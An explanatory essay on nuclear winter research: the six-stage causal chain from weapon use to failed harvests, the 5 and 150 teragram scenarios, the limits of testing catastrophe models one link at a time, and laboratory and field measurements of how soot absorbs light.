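# Testing catastrophe models one link at a time: nuclear winter and the interactions that such tests miss

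## The chain from burning cities to failed harvests, and why it cannot be tested whole

Nuclear winter is a long cooling of the Earth's surface that could follow a nuclear war. Most of the cooling would come from the smoke of burning cities, not from the explosions themselves. Some of the soot would rise too high for rain to wash it out, and for years it would absorb sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Colder, darker and drier growing seasons would then cut harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists have studied this hypothesis since the early 1980s, but they still disagree about how severe the cooling would be, mainly because they disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to escape the rain.

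Testing the whole hypothesis would require a nuclear war, so researchers test its steps separately. They measure how strongly soot absorbs light, track the smoke of large wildfires, and observe how volcanic eruptions affect the weather. Good tests of every step can teach them quite a lot about the whole sequence if the steps affect one another only in the ways they assumed, but possibly much less if the steps interact in other ways.

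### Six stages

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is the fullest recent account of the sequence. It was produced by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, after Congress called for the study in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The committee divided the path from war to harm into a causal chain of six stages, in which the output of each stage is the input to the next.

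1. Weapon use. Governments and commanders choose how many warheads to explode, of what yield, at what height and over which targets. What passes on is heat and blast at particular places. The heat can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast damages buildings and starts further fires.
2. Fire and emissions. The ignitions die out, spread or merge into a firestorm, depending on the fuel and the weather. The output is a quantity of smoke of a certain composition, along with the heat that drives it upward.
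3. Smoke rise and transport. Hot air lifts the smoke, rain removes part of it, and winds spread the rest. The next stage receives whatever smoke remains at each height and latitude, for as long as it stays there.
4. Physical climate. The smoke blocks sunlight. Land cools fast and oceans slowly, rainfall changes within 10 to 14 days, and the ozone layer thins. What passes on is an altered climate: new temperatures, light, rain and ultraviolet radiation, season by season.
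5. Ecosystems. Cold probably slows growth in high-latitude forests, while the effect on drylands could go either way, because less rain falls but less water evaporates. In the worst cases marine plants lose up to half the light they use. The output is a change in what land and water can supply.
6. Society. The committee put farming here, as a service that ecosystems provide to people. Lost crops and livestock lead on to hunger, disease, displacement and broken trade.

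The committee's diagram is less linear than the list. It has double-headed arrows where a later stage also affects an earlier one. For example, people who have lost their harvests might clear forest at lower latitudes for new fields, which would change the ecosystems that stage five describes.

In the second stage, the mass of smoke is the area burned, times the fuel per unit of area, times the fraction of that fuel that burns, times the smoke given off per unit of fuel burned. All four factors are uncertain for a modern city, and because they multiply, a twofold error in each could make the result wrong by a factor of sixteen.

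### What is in the smoke, and how high it goes

The two most important ingredients of the smoke are black carbon, the part of soot that strongly absorbs light, and organic carbon, the other carbon compounds, which mostly scatter light and can coat black carbon particles. The ratio between them affects both how dark the smoke is and how high it rises, because black carbon warms the air around it in sunlight and the warm air can carry the smoke higher, an effect known as self-lofting. The composition of the smoke, which is stage two, therefore helps determine what happens in stage three. The National Academies committee called this ratio highly uncertain and crucial for how far smoke rises and how long it stays up.

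Studies of nuclear winter measure smoke in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes. The hypothesis involves little smoke relative to the size of the planet. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, 5 Tg comes to about a hundredth of a gram per square metre.

How long smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. The troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, extends to about 8 kilometres near the poles and 17 in the tropics. Air there generally gets colder with height, so warm air rises from below and forms clouds, and rain and snow remove smoke within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the layer above, air gets warmer with height, which limits vertical mixing, and there is almost no rain. Particles leave mainly through the stratosphere's slow circulation, which carries them down and takes about three years to turn over. Smoke that reaches this layer can last for years, long enough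 to spoil several harvests in a row.

### The 1983 calculation

Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to smoke in a 1982 article in the journal *Ambio*. According to the National Academies' summary, they assumed two months of wildland fires, estimated 200 to 400 Tg of airborne particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere, and found that noon sunlight at the ground in summer would fall by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not calculate how cold it would get.

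Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan took that step a year later, in *Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions*. It was the first study to join the links from explosive yield to fires, smoke, dimming and temperature. They added burning cities to the wildland fires and simulated wars of 100 to 25,000 megatons. Their baseline war of 5,000 megatons produced about 225 Tg of smoke, just over half of it from urban and suburban fires. They assumed the smoke was 30 percent black carbon and 70 percent organic carbon. Simulated temperatures in the interiors of northern continents fell by up to about 35°C, to a minimum near −23°C.

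The link from smoke to darkness runs through optical depth, a measure of how much a layer dims sunlight. The direct beam from an overhead sun falls by the factor e to the minus optical depth. Across the 1983 scenarios optical depth ran from about 0.5, which lets through some 61 percent of the direct beam, to about 20, which lets through roughly two parts in a billion. (Scattered light still reaches the ground, so the surface would not be quite that dark.)

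Only about 5 percent of the baseline smoke, or some 11 Tg, started out in the stratosphere, and the heavy dimming lasted three to four weeks. This was a sudden freeze, mostly under smoke in the lower atmosphere. Later work differs considerably. In 1985 a National Research Council study with a baseline of 6,500 megatons found cooling of 10 to 20°C, with the low point 10 to 25 days after the war. Its smoke estimates for different scenarios ranged from 20 to 650 Tg, a more than thirtyfold spread before any climate calculation. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recounts that the large studies of that decade softened the most extreme freezing predictions but still concluded that a superpower war would be a global climatic catastrophe.

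### Two standard wars

Much of the modern work starts in the middle of the chain. A climate modeller puts a fixed mass of black carbon into the simulated upper atmosphere and computes what follows, so different groups can compare results without first agreeing about the fires. The standard amounts are 5 Tg, which represents a war between India and Pakistan, and 150 Tg, which represents a war between the United States and Russia.

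The 5 Tg figure comes from Toon and colleagues in 2007, whose method the National Academies describe. They supposed that two countries each explode 50 weapons of 15 kilotons over densely populated urban areas. They assumed that each weapon burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that there are 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. For the thirteen countries they considered, the estimates ranged from 0.85 Tg of soot for Israel to 5.22 Tg for China. Alan Robock and colleagues then put 5 Tg into a climate model, in which global average temperature fell by at most 1.25°C, precipitation fell by about a tenth, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years. This is milder than the nuclear winter described in 1983, but a decade of it would still be a concern for farmers.

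For the larger war, Ross reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies found cooling at least as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age, even with today's smaller arsenals. The 150 here is a mass of soot and is not related to the 150 warheads in one of the National Academies' scenarios, which describes a regional war.

These cases assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires as well as the climate for a war like the one Toon's group had imagined. The National Academies note that with 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, their climate model cooled by up to 2°C, if anything more than Robock's. But their fire model lifted only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg of black carbon above 12 kilometres, too little to cause a statistically significant change in temperature. The two groups therefore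 roughly agree on the effect of 5 Tg, but their estimates of how much soot would reach the stratosphere differ more than twentyfold.

### The 2025 review and the UN panel

Congress wanted an independent review of what could happen in the weeks to decades after nuclear wars of various sizes, excluding radioactive fallout. The National Academies committee was to examine the tools for simulating each stage, identify uncertainties and gaps in the data, and recommend improvements. It ran no models itself. It set out four scenarios for others to use, with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation, but did not estimate how much smoke, cooling or hunger any of them would cause.

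The committee judged the ability to simulate the climate system "relatively robust" but found much less understanding of weapon use, fire, ecosystems and society. In its final assessment, uncertainty was greatest in fire and emissions, near the start of the chain, and in the effects on ecosystem services and society, at the end. Climate simulation, the best-understood part, therefore takes its input from one poorly understood part and supplies the input to another.

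The committee mostly declined to say which of the conflicting fire studies was more credible. Ross points out that the disagreement has long followed institutional lines, with university and civilian scientists expecting severe cooling and weapons-laboratory scientists doubting it, and suggests that institutional interests have shaped how each side judges the uncertainties. That may well explain why the argument has lasted, but it can't settle how high the smoke rises, and the data that might are thin. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) for a lecture Toon was due to give in October 2026, said that no measurements existed of smoke from burning buildings and that no US federal agency had developed a research programme. Toon has been a party to this dispute since 1983, but the committee also asked for new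 field measurements of what urban fires emit.

A second official assessment is under way. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Its 21 members will report to the Assembly in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The last UN study of the subject dates from 1988. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), Cetto, the panel's chair, told diplomats that it had split into three working groups: one on physical effects, including fire and climate, one on direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and one on cascading economic and social damage. Some panellists sit on more than one group, and a scientific secretary looks for gaps between the groups. In early November 2026 Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear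 weapons, still listed the panel among efforts in progress in *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

### Kinds of test

A *component test* tests one link alone, with inputs the experimenter sets. For example, an experimenter can burn a known fuel in a laboratory and measure how much light the soot absorbs. Running a climate model with exactly 5 Tg of soot is similar in structure, but the run alone does not compare the model with anything in nature.

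An *end-to-end test* means applying the first cause and observing the final outcome. For nuclear winter, that would mean fighting a war and then measuring the harvests. The closest precedent is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which set both cities on fire. But only two weapons were used, and the National Academies committee considered it unclear whether they had any global environmental effect. Even a real war would give only one observation, for one set of targets in one season.

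A *partial end-to-end test* lies between these. It is an event or experiment that exercises several consecutive links together, but not all of them. A large wildfire can exercise the links from ignition to smoke in the stratosphere. A volcanic eruption exercises later links, from particles in the stratosphere to their effects on climate. The committee relied on such analogues and called them inherently imperfect. Forests differ from cities, and volcanic particles in the stratosphere are mostly sulfate, which reflects sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it.

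*Validation* means checking a model against observations for a stated purpose, which is separate from checking that its code solves its equations correctly. The purpose matters; the committee warned, for example, that nobody can predict how ecosystems would respond to sudden cooling simply by reversing the results of studies of gradual warming. *Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits a set of data, and the calibration range is the span of conditions in those data. Modellers have calibrated marine ecosystem models to the present-day ocean, so a dark, abruptly cooling ocean lies outside the calibration range.

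All of these tests can go well and still miss an *interaction*, where the effect of one link depends on the state of another. Ocean plankton might be an example. Smoke would deprive them of visible light, while thinner ozone would expose them to more ultraviolet, and the National Academies committee noted that current models fail to capture the two stresses together. If plankton short of light are also worse at repairing ultraviolet damage, the joint loss will exceed the sum of the separate losses, and separate experiments on dim light and ultraviolet would not reveal this, even if both were sound.

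The committee's main proposal for further work has the same problem. The committee wants a series of model comparisons in which each group gives the next a prescribed range of inputs, so that one stage's uncertainty doesn't carry over into the next. This is a sensible way to find weak links, but at each step it holds fixed the quantities through which a later link could affect an earlier one.

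## The theory: when tests of the parts do and do not support the whole

The six-stage chain from war to hunger has a simple mathematical form. If each link is a function, from f₁ for weapon use to f₆ for society, then the harm that follows from a decision to use weapons is a composition of functions:

harm = f₆(f₅(f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(decision))))))

If the world really has this form, component tests carry over to the whole, and one can calculate how well. Take two neighbouring links, f and then g. Suppose experiments give f to within an error a and g to within an error b, and the output of g changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input. The prediction for the pair is then wrong by at most b + La, which is the error in g plus the effect of f's error on g's output. The same reasoning extends to six links. Errors can grow along the chain if L is greater than 1, but one can always calculate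 a limit on them from the component tests.

Four conditions must hold for this to work:

1. Researchers have tested each link over the inputs it will receive.
2. No later link acts back on an earlier one.
3. The links share no hidden common cause.
4. No link is missing.

### How each condition can fail

The error b is known only for inputs that somebody has tried, and even simple systems can behave in qualitatively different ways outside that range. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a Sandia National Laboratories report on checking simulations of gas and liquid flow, gives the example of a smooth flow of one ordinary fluid along fixed walls. The flow is described by a single quantity, the Reynolds number, which measures the fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. As that number changes, a steady flow can become unsteady, or a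 two-dimensional flow can become three-dimensional. Smoke from a large war would be a much bigger departure from tested inputs, since no fire in the satellite era has put anything near 150 Tg into the stratosphere.

Feedback causes a different problem. Smoke warms the stratosphere, the warming changes the winds, and the winds help determine how long the smoke stays. Because the physical climate (stage four) acts back on smoke transport (stage three), the two have to be computed together. In the simplest case, every change feeds back a further change that is a fraction k of its size, so the total is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), times the original change. A k of 0.5 doubles the original change, and a k of 0.8 multiplies it by five. A test of smoke transport that holds the climate fixed can't measure k.

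The season of the war could be a common cause that makes two distant links worse together. Self-lofting is stronger in summer sunlight, and summer is also when most northern crops are in the ground. A researcher who averaged each link over the year and then multiplied the averages would underestimate the harm, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and here the covariance is positive. Making the season an input to both links would easily fix this error. Common causes that nobody has noticed are more worrying, because modelers can't correct for them this way.

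Before Crutzen and Birks wrote about smoke in 1982, it was a missing link: assessments of nuclear war's global effects had largely left it out. More careful measurements of blast, heat and fallout wouldn't have revealed the omission. A subtler problem arises when a model includes every link but passes too little information between them. Many modern climate simulations start with only a mass of black carbon, so if organic carbon matters further down the chain, they can't include its effect.

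### An invented example

Let the smoke burden over time be the mass of smoke times its lifetime. In a made-up example with arbitrary units, an experimenter releases a mass of 5, finds a lifetime of 2 and calculates a burden of 10. If the lifetime is fixed, doubling the mass to 10 doubles the burden to 20.

Now suppose that self-lofting is stronger in thicker smoke, so that the lifetime is 1 + 0.2 × mass. At a mass of 5, the lifetime is still 2 and the burden is still 10. Doubling the mass to 10 raises the lifetime to 3 and triples the burden to 30, even though the experimenter measured both links correctly at the smaller mass.

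A second measurement might not help much. At masses of 0.5 and 1 the lifetimes would be 1.1 and 1.2, a difference of about 9 percent, and instruments with a 10 percent error could easily miss it. Anyone who then assumed a constant lifetime of 1.2 would predict a burden of 12 at a mass of 10, less than half the true value.

The experimenter's mistake can fairly be described either as not testing the lifetime over the range that mattered or as overlooking its dependence on mass. If the experimenter treats mass as an input to lifetime and measures lifetime for masses up to 10, the composition gives exactly 30. Component tests can therefore capture interactions in principle, but they miss them when nobody knows which input to vary.

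Varying everything is rarely affordable. O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, recounts that in 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling": to understand cause and effect, make no more than one change to a model at a time. With ten factors and two settings for each, that takes 11 runs including the baseline. It makes causes much easier to find, but it misses any effect that needs two changes together. Trying every combination would take 1,024 runs. (Variance-based sensitivity analysis can find joint effects more cheaply, but only those already in the model's equations.)

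### The validation hierarchy

Engineers often have to rely on simulations of events they cannot test. Oberkampf and Trucano's examples include the catastrophic failure of a full-size reactor containment building and a fire spreading through a high-rise office block. Treaties can also rule out a complete test, as with nuclear weapons, which US laboratories now certify without nuclear explosions. For such cases, Oberkampf and Trucano recommend comparing the simulation with experiments on four tiers.

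| Tier | What the experimenter tests | Physical processes acting together | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit problems | Simple, special-purpose apparatus | One | High, with known inputs and a full analysis of uncertainty |
| Benchmark cases | Specially made hardware with the main features of a subsystem | Two or three | Good, with most inputs known |
| Subsystem cases | Actual parts of the real system | Usually three or more | Limited, with only some inputs known |
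| Complete system | The real thing under realistic conditions | All | Very limited, often with no estimate of error |

Tests further down the table are more realistic, but their data are worse. Measuring how much light the soot from one fuel absorbs is a unit problem. Wildfires and volcanic eruptions, despite their size, are more like benchmark cases because they involve different materials from the ones of interest. A subsystem test would need a burning modern city with instruments around and above it. For nuclear winter, then, the complete-system tier is empty and the subsystem tier is nearly empty.

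The main loss is the chance to see processes act on one another. Oberkampf and Trucano advise that when experimenters simplify from one tier to the next, it is most important to separate coupled physical processes, because the coupling usually contains the strongest nonlinearity. This makes for clean experiments, but the simpler tiers leave out what someone worried about interactions most needs to check. They acknowledge that the approach "rests heavily on linear-system thinking" and loses some of its strength when the coupling between tiers is strong and nonlinear.

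Without tests in the realistic tiers, the prediction is also a larger extrapolation from the data. Oberkampf and Trucano treat a validation result as a historical statement that a model matched certain experiments to a certain accuracy. Any use of the model outside those cases is an inference, and they knew of no general mathematical method for calculating how fast that inference weakens as the process becomes more complex, or even how "nearby" a new case is to the old ones.

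A complete test would not settle everything either. They write the gap between nature and a computed result as the sum of four terms: the error in the measurement, the error in the model's physics, and two kinds of numerical error. These errors can cancel, so a simulation can match a real event even when none of the terms is zero. Experimenters would discover such cancellation by testing at the simpler tiers.

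### Accidents without a faulty part

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow set out to write a theory of accidents, which he thought engineering and social science both lacked. His *Normal accidents* argues that accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In a tightly coupled one, trouble in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. A system can have one feature without the other. Perrow's article *Normal Accidents* contrasts a dam, which is tightly coupled, so that one failure brings on others, with a university, which is full of unexpected interactions but has enough slack to replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision.

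Perrow was writing about systems that people build, but his distinction is also useful for nuclear winter. The physical half of the chain is tightly coupled because nobody can remove smoke from the stratosphere. Grain stocks, trade and substitute crops give the food supply more slack. An overlooked interaction among the physical links would therefore be harder to correct than one among the social links.

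The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her view that "safety is a system property, not a component property", so engineers must control it at the level of the system. Leveson (2004) observed that most accident models describe a chain of events, which works well for failures of physical parts and for relatively simple systems. She argued that the systems people now build are near the limits of what those models can handle.

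Her claim is right about safety, but it doesn't imply that tests of parts are uninformative. The composition at the start of this section describes a property of the whole that follows from the parts exactly when the four conditions hold. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a comment on an aviation case, makes the related point that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. If so, an experimenter can test it like any other part, provided somebody knows it exists.

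### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that numerical models of natural systems cannot be validated. Such models are open systems, unlike a mathematical proof, in which symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside can upset the result. A groundwater model, for example, uses incomplete data, applies measurements from small samples to blocks many metres across, and is tested against observations that depend on further assumptions. If the model fails, it may be hard to tell which assumption is wrong. A successful test confirms the model only partially, because a different model might have produced the same output or two errors might have cancelled.

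This objection to component tests is weaker than it looks, because it applies to every empirical test, including a complete one, and so gives no reason to prefer one kind to another. It does rule out certainty, but few modellers would claim that.

One of their notes contains more damaging evidence. It cites a review of five post-audits, which compare an old forecast with what later happened. The model did not predict the future accurately in any of the five. Usually the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it, and several had calibrated their models on records too short to cover the natural range of conditions. These errors amount to leaving out a link and testing over the wrong inputs. Five cases is a small sample, but people had already declared these models valid.

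Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that in a complex simulation such as a coupled climate model, it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine how much each module contributes to the model's successes and failures. The atmosphere, ocean and cloud modules interact throughout the run instead of each finishing a calculation and handing over the result, so the output comes from all of them jointly.

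Part of the reason is calibration, which climate modellers often call tuning. According to *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016), a typical cloud scheme contains more than two dozen parameters, most without a clear physical meaning. Modellers judge a setting by how the whole model behaves, so errors in one part end up compensating for errors in another. A module may therefore work well only when combined with the particular errors it was tuned alongside. This matters for nuclear winter because errors that cancel in the present climate need not cancel when smoke darkens the sky.

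O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists do trace errors to particular modules. Modellers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that new emissions data made their simulated surface too warm. They reran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified its cloud components as the main cause. In a 1995 comparison of 15 models, Peter Gleckler and colleagues found that some implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the simulated clouds, and when they made corrections based on observed cloud effects, the implied heat transport ran in the right direction.

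These cases refute the claim that tracing errors is impossible. O'Loughlin notes that a holist could still answer that the clouds were at fault only in combination with the rest of the model, but a holist could say that whatever anyone found, so no evidence could count against it. The cases carry less weight for nuclear winter. In both, the scientists knew that something was wrong before they looked for the cause, because they had an expected or observed value to compare with the model's. No one has observed a nuclear winter, so there are no such observations to reveal an error.

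### Good enough for what?

In *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker (2020) avoids the dispute over validation by proposing to test whether a model is adequate for a purpose. Modellers simplify deliberately, so everyone knows from the outset that a model is false in some respects, and trying to confirm it as a whole makes little sense. Parker distinguishes success in one instance of use from reliability in a type of use, where the user is very likely to succeed each time. For example, US hurricane forecasters might want a model to predict whether the sea will rise above hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours. Adequacy then depends on the forecasters, their method and the circumstances as well as on the physics. The model's success at other tasks may be irrelevant. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists applied this idea by giving some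 models less weight in estimates of future warming but not in estimates of certain other variables.

In the invented example, the naive prediction was 20 and the true burden was 30. The prediction is good enough to show that crops will fail if they fail at any burden above 8, but it gives the wrong answer if they fail only above 25. An interaction matters only when it is large enough to change the conclusion somebody needs. A model could therefore be adequate for showing that a war would cause dangerous cooling but useless for predicting the third year's wheat harvest.

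Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. Scientists assessing a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, had wanted models that were "adequate" for showing compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. The warning is fair, but it is a reason to defend the purpose openly, not to stop judging models by their purpose.

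Parker's stricter standard is harder to meet. Storm surges recur, so forecasters can build a record of success and failure, but nuclear winter has no such record. Modelers must instead show that the model represents the important processes well enough, and most of that evidence has to come from component tests. This is probably the best argument for them. Experimenters can also repeat these tests, and one test can sometimes settle a question on its own. For example, if almost no soot reaches the stratosphere, the quality of the crop model hardly matters. There is also some practical support, since Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, credit systematic checking with making simulations fundamentally more credible in fields such as reactor safety.

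A defender of component tests can also ask critics which interaction they think the tests miss. A real interaction has to work through some physical route, and once someone names the route, an experimenter can usually find a way to vary it. But someone has to think of the interaction first, and no number of tests on the listed links can show that the list is complete. This is why partial end-to-end tests are valuable. When a wildfire carries smoke into the stratosphere, all the interactions between the links involved are present, including any that nobody had thought of.

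## Laboratory and field measurements of how soot absorbs light and ages

Researchers can make soot in a laboratory, weigh it and shine light through it, so they can test this part of the chain on its own. After more than forty years of such tests, they agree fairly well on how strongly a gram of fresh soot absorbs sunlight, but much less on how a few days in the air change the soot or how much of it a burning city would produce.

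### What the experiments measure

The main quantity is the mass absorption cross-section, the area of sunlight that one gram of airborne material absorbs. *Spectral optical properties of soot* (Heuser, Di Biagio and colleagues, 2025) gives 7.5 ± 1.2 square metres per gram as the commonly accepted value for black carbon in green light. Tami Bond and Robert Bergstrom proposed that value in 2006, and a 2020 reassessment gave 8.0. A gram of well-dispersed soot therefore absorbs about as much light as a black sheet the size of a small bedroom floor.

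Smoke particles also scatter light, and the single-scattering albedo is the share of intercepted light that they scatter. Much of the scattered light continues towards the ground, whereas absorbed light heats the smoke. The National Academies committee cites albedos of 0.82 to 0.94 for forest smoke over Brazil. The blackest soot that Heuser and colleagues made had an albedo of 0.10. A layer of that soot could therefore turn at least five times as much sunlight into heat as a layer of the forest smoke that intercepted the same amount.

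Calculating these numbers instead of measuring them requires the material's refractive index, a complex number whose real part describes how much the material bends light and whose imaginary part describes how strongly it absorbs light. The refractive index gives an exact answer for a smooth sphere of known size. But soot particles from flames are branching chains of carbon beads, each a few tens of nanometres across.

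The shape of a soot cluster usually has little effect on how much light it absorbs. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a 1986 review for an international scientific committee, explain that light can reach nearly every bead in an open chain, so each bead absorbs almost as if it were alone. Laboratories using different techniques consistently measured absorption of 8 to 10 square metres per gram for clusters of all sizes, except when the clusters became very compact.

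The small size of the particles also explains why smoke cools the ground. Smoke blocks incoming sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape, because small particles interact strongly with visible light and weakly with the much longer waves that carry heat away from the Earth. As a rough rule, Pittock and colleagues put the effect at those longer wavelengths at a tenth of the effect on visible light. Wildfire plumes are obvious in visible-light satellite images but disappear at a wavelength of 10 micrometres.

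All this applies to mature, nearly pure black carbon. Heuser and colleagues tested how absorption changes with the soot's composition. In 22 experiments, they burned propane with different amounts of air and fed the soot into a 4.2-cubic-metre steel chamber. The absorption cross-section was 4.6 square metres per gram when black carbon made up 79 percent of the carbon in the soot, and 1.0 when essentially all the carbon was organic. They combined these results with published data on other fuels and fitted an exponential curve, which rises from 1.3 for purely organic soot to 7.9 for pure black carbon.

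Because the curve bends, a modeller can't average the two ends. For soot with half its carbon in each form, the average is more than 40 percent above the curve. So the cross-section is not much use until the share of black carbon is known, and that share is in doubt. The National Academies committee notes that simulated smoke with about 2.5 percent black carbon reproduced the rise of Australian wildfire smoke, while some war simulations assume pure black carbon.

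### How much light 5 and 150 teragrams would absorb

The absorption cross-section of black carbon can be used to estimate how much light the soot would absorb in the two standard war scenarios. In one of them, 5 Tg of black carbon spread evenly over the Earth comes to 0.0098 grams per square metre. Multiplying this by a cross-section of 7.5 square metres per gram gives an absorption optical depth of about 0.07, so 93 percent of an overhead beam gets through.

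For 150 Tg of soot, the optical depth is about 2.2, thirty times that for 5 Tg, and 11 percent of the light gets through. Thirty times as much soot thus absorbs only about twelve or thirteen times as much light, 89 percent of the beam instead of 7. Absorption saturates because each additional 5 Tg absorbs about 7 percent of the light that reaches it, and only 12 percent of the beam is left after the first 145 Tg. The last 5 Tg therefore removes less than one percentage point of the beam.

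Because absorption saturates, an error in the laboratory value changes the fraction of light absorbed only slightly but can change the fraction transmitted by a large factor. Across Bond and Bergstrom's range of uncertainty, 150 Tg of soot would absorb between 84 and 92 percent of the beam, which makes little difference to the heating of the smoke. But the transmitted light would range from 16 percent down to 8, and that twofold difference could matter a great deal to a plant. Whether the laboratory value is precise enough therefore depends on whether the next link uses the absorbed or the transmitted light.

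The estimate leaves out scattering, which would dim the ground further, and assumes that the sun is overhead. When the sun is 60 degrees from overhead, its light crosses twice as much smoke, and only about 1 percent gets through 150 Tg. The estimate also assumes that the smoke is spread evenly, but it would be patchy in the first weeks. If the same 150 Tg covered only half the planet, the ground beneath it would be almost dark, but about 51 percent of the beam would get through on average over the whole planet, rather than 11 percent. Pittock and colleagues calculated an absorption optical depth of 2.3 for just 30 Tg, because they spread it over half the Northern Hemisphere and used a cross-section of 10.

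### Ageing, and a doubling that failed to appear

Within days of leaving the flame, soot collects organic compounds, sulfates and water. A transparent coating can act as a lens that bends extra light into the black core, so the same gram of carbon absorbs more. Pittock and colleagues cited calculations in which a spherical shell around a spherical core raised absorption by as much as two or three times. They also pointed out that a liquid coating might collapse the soot's open chains, and that if the coating later evaporated, the compact remnant would absorb less than the original. Their evidence was ambiguous, since measurements of wood smoke showed no increase in absorption while measurements of Arctic haze suggested one.

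Doubling the light that each gram of soot absorbs would have very different effects in the two standard wars. With 5 Tg of soot, absorption would rise from 7 percent of the beam to 14, almost the same effect as doubling the amount of soot. With 150 Tg, absorption would rise only from 89 percent to 99, though the light that gets through would fall from 11 percent to about 1.

Later laboratory experiments found that coating soot can nearly double the light it absorbs, and many climate models assumed a similar increase. In *Radiative Absorption Enhancements Due to the Mixing State of Atmospheric Black Carbon* (2012), Christopher Cappa and colleagues sampled outdoor air in two regions of California and measured how much light the particles absorbed before and after heating drove off their coatings. The coatings raised absorption by only 6 percent on average, and this increase grew weakly as the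 air aged.

In *Radiative absorption enhancements by black carbon controlled by particle-to-particle heterogeneity in composition* (2020), Laura Fierce and colleagues found a better explanation than measurement error for the gap between laboratory and field results. Part of the gap arose from treating particles as cores inside concentric shells, which generally exaggerates absorption because real particles are less regular. More of it arose because models typically gave every particle the average amount of coating, while in real air some particles carry a great deal and many carry very little. When Fierce and colleagues included both effects, their calculations agreed with both the laboratory and field measurements.

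A made-up example shows why differences in coating between particles matter so much. Suppose that a coating four times as heavy as the soot core raises absorption by 80 percent, and that one forty times as heavy raises it by only 100 percent, because the lens effect levels off. If every particle has the lighter coating, the soot absorbs 80 percent more light than it would bare. If the same total amount of coating is instead on one particle in ten, each of those particles has the heavier coating and the rest are bare, so total absorption rises by a tenth of 100 percent, or 10 percent.

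The laboratory result was therefore correct for the particles tested but did not hold in Californian air. The experimenters had varied the obvious factor, the thickness of the coating, but absorption outdoors also depended on how unevenly the coating was distributed among the particles. That information is lost when only the average thickness is passed from one calculation to the next. Scientists discovered the problem because they could measure outdoor air.

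The 6 percent figure may not apply to smoke from a nuclear war. In a dense plume, particles collide and stick together, which might even out their coatings and bring the increase closer to the laboratory value. The Californian air also contained fresh and old soot from many sources, while a burning city would release an enormous amount at once. For now, modellers should probably try the whole range from almost no increase to a doubling.

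Coatings also affect how long soot stays in the air. Fresh soot tends to repel water, and Pittock and colleagues expected urban smoke to become easier for rain to remove as it aged. In the lower atmosphere, the coating that makes a particle darker may therefore also shorten its time in the air, so a study that changed only the absorption would overstate the dimming. In the stratosphere, the particle could stay dark and remain aloft.

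### How much soot comes from a kilogram of fuel

The emission factor is the mass of smoke, or of black carbon alone, that a fire gives off per kilogram of fuel burned. When the nuclear winter hypothesis appeared, few good measurements existed for the materials in cities, so US laboratories began to make them.

Most of the early fires were tiny. In *Size Fractionation of Black and Organic Particulate Carbon from Fires*, Dod, Mowrer and colleagues (1985) burned plywood, solid Douglas fir, birch and polyurethane foam in 18 test fires, and analysed one fire of each material in full. The wood samples were about 15 centimetres across. The mass of smoke was 0.3 to 2.3 percent of the fuel's mass, and the mass of black carbon was at most about 0.3 percent. The solid fir was hard to keep alight and gave the most smoke, but only about 1 percent of that smoke was black carbon. The foam gave a seventh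 as much smoke, nearly all of it black carbon, so ranking the two materials by total smoke would put their effects on sunlight in the wrong order.

Even the measurement of black carbon was uncertain for some fuels. Dod and colleagues measured it in two ways, by heating the sample and by shining a laser through it. The results generally agreed within 15 percent for wood but differed by a factor of two for the foam.

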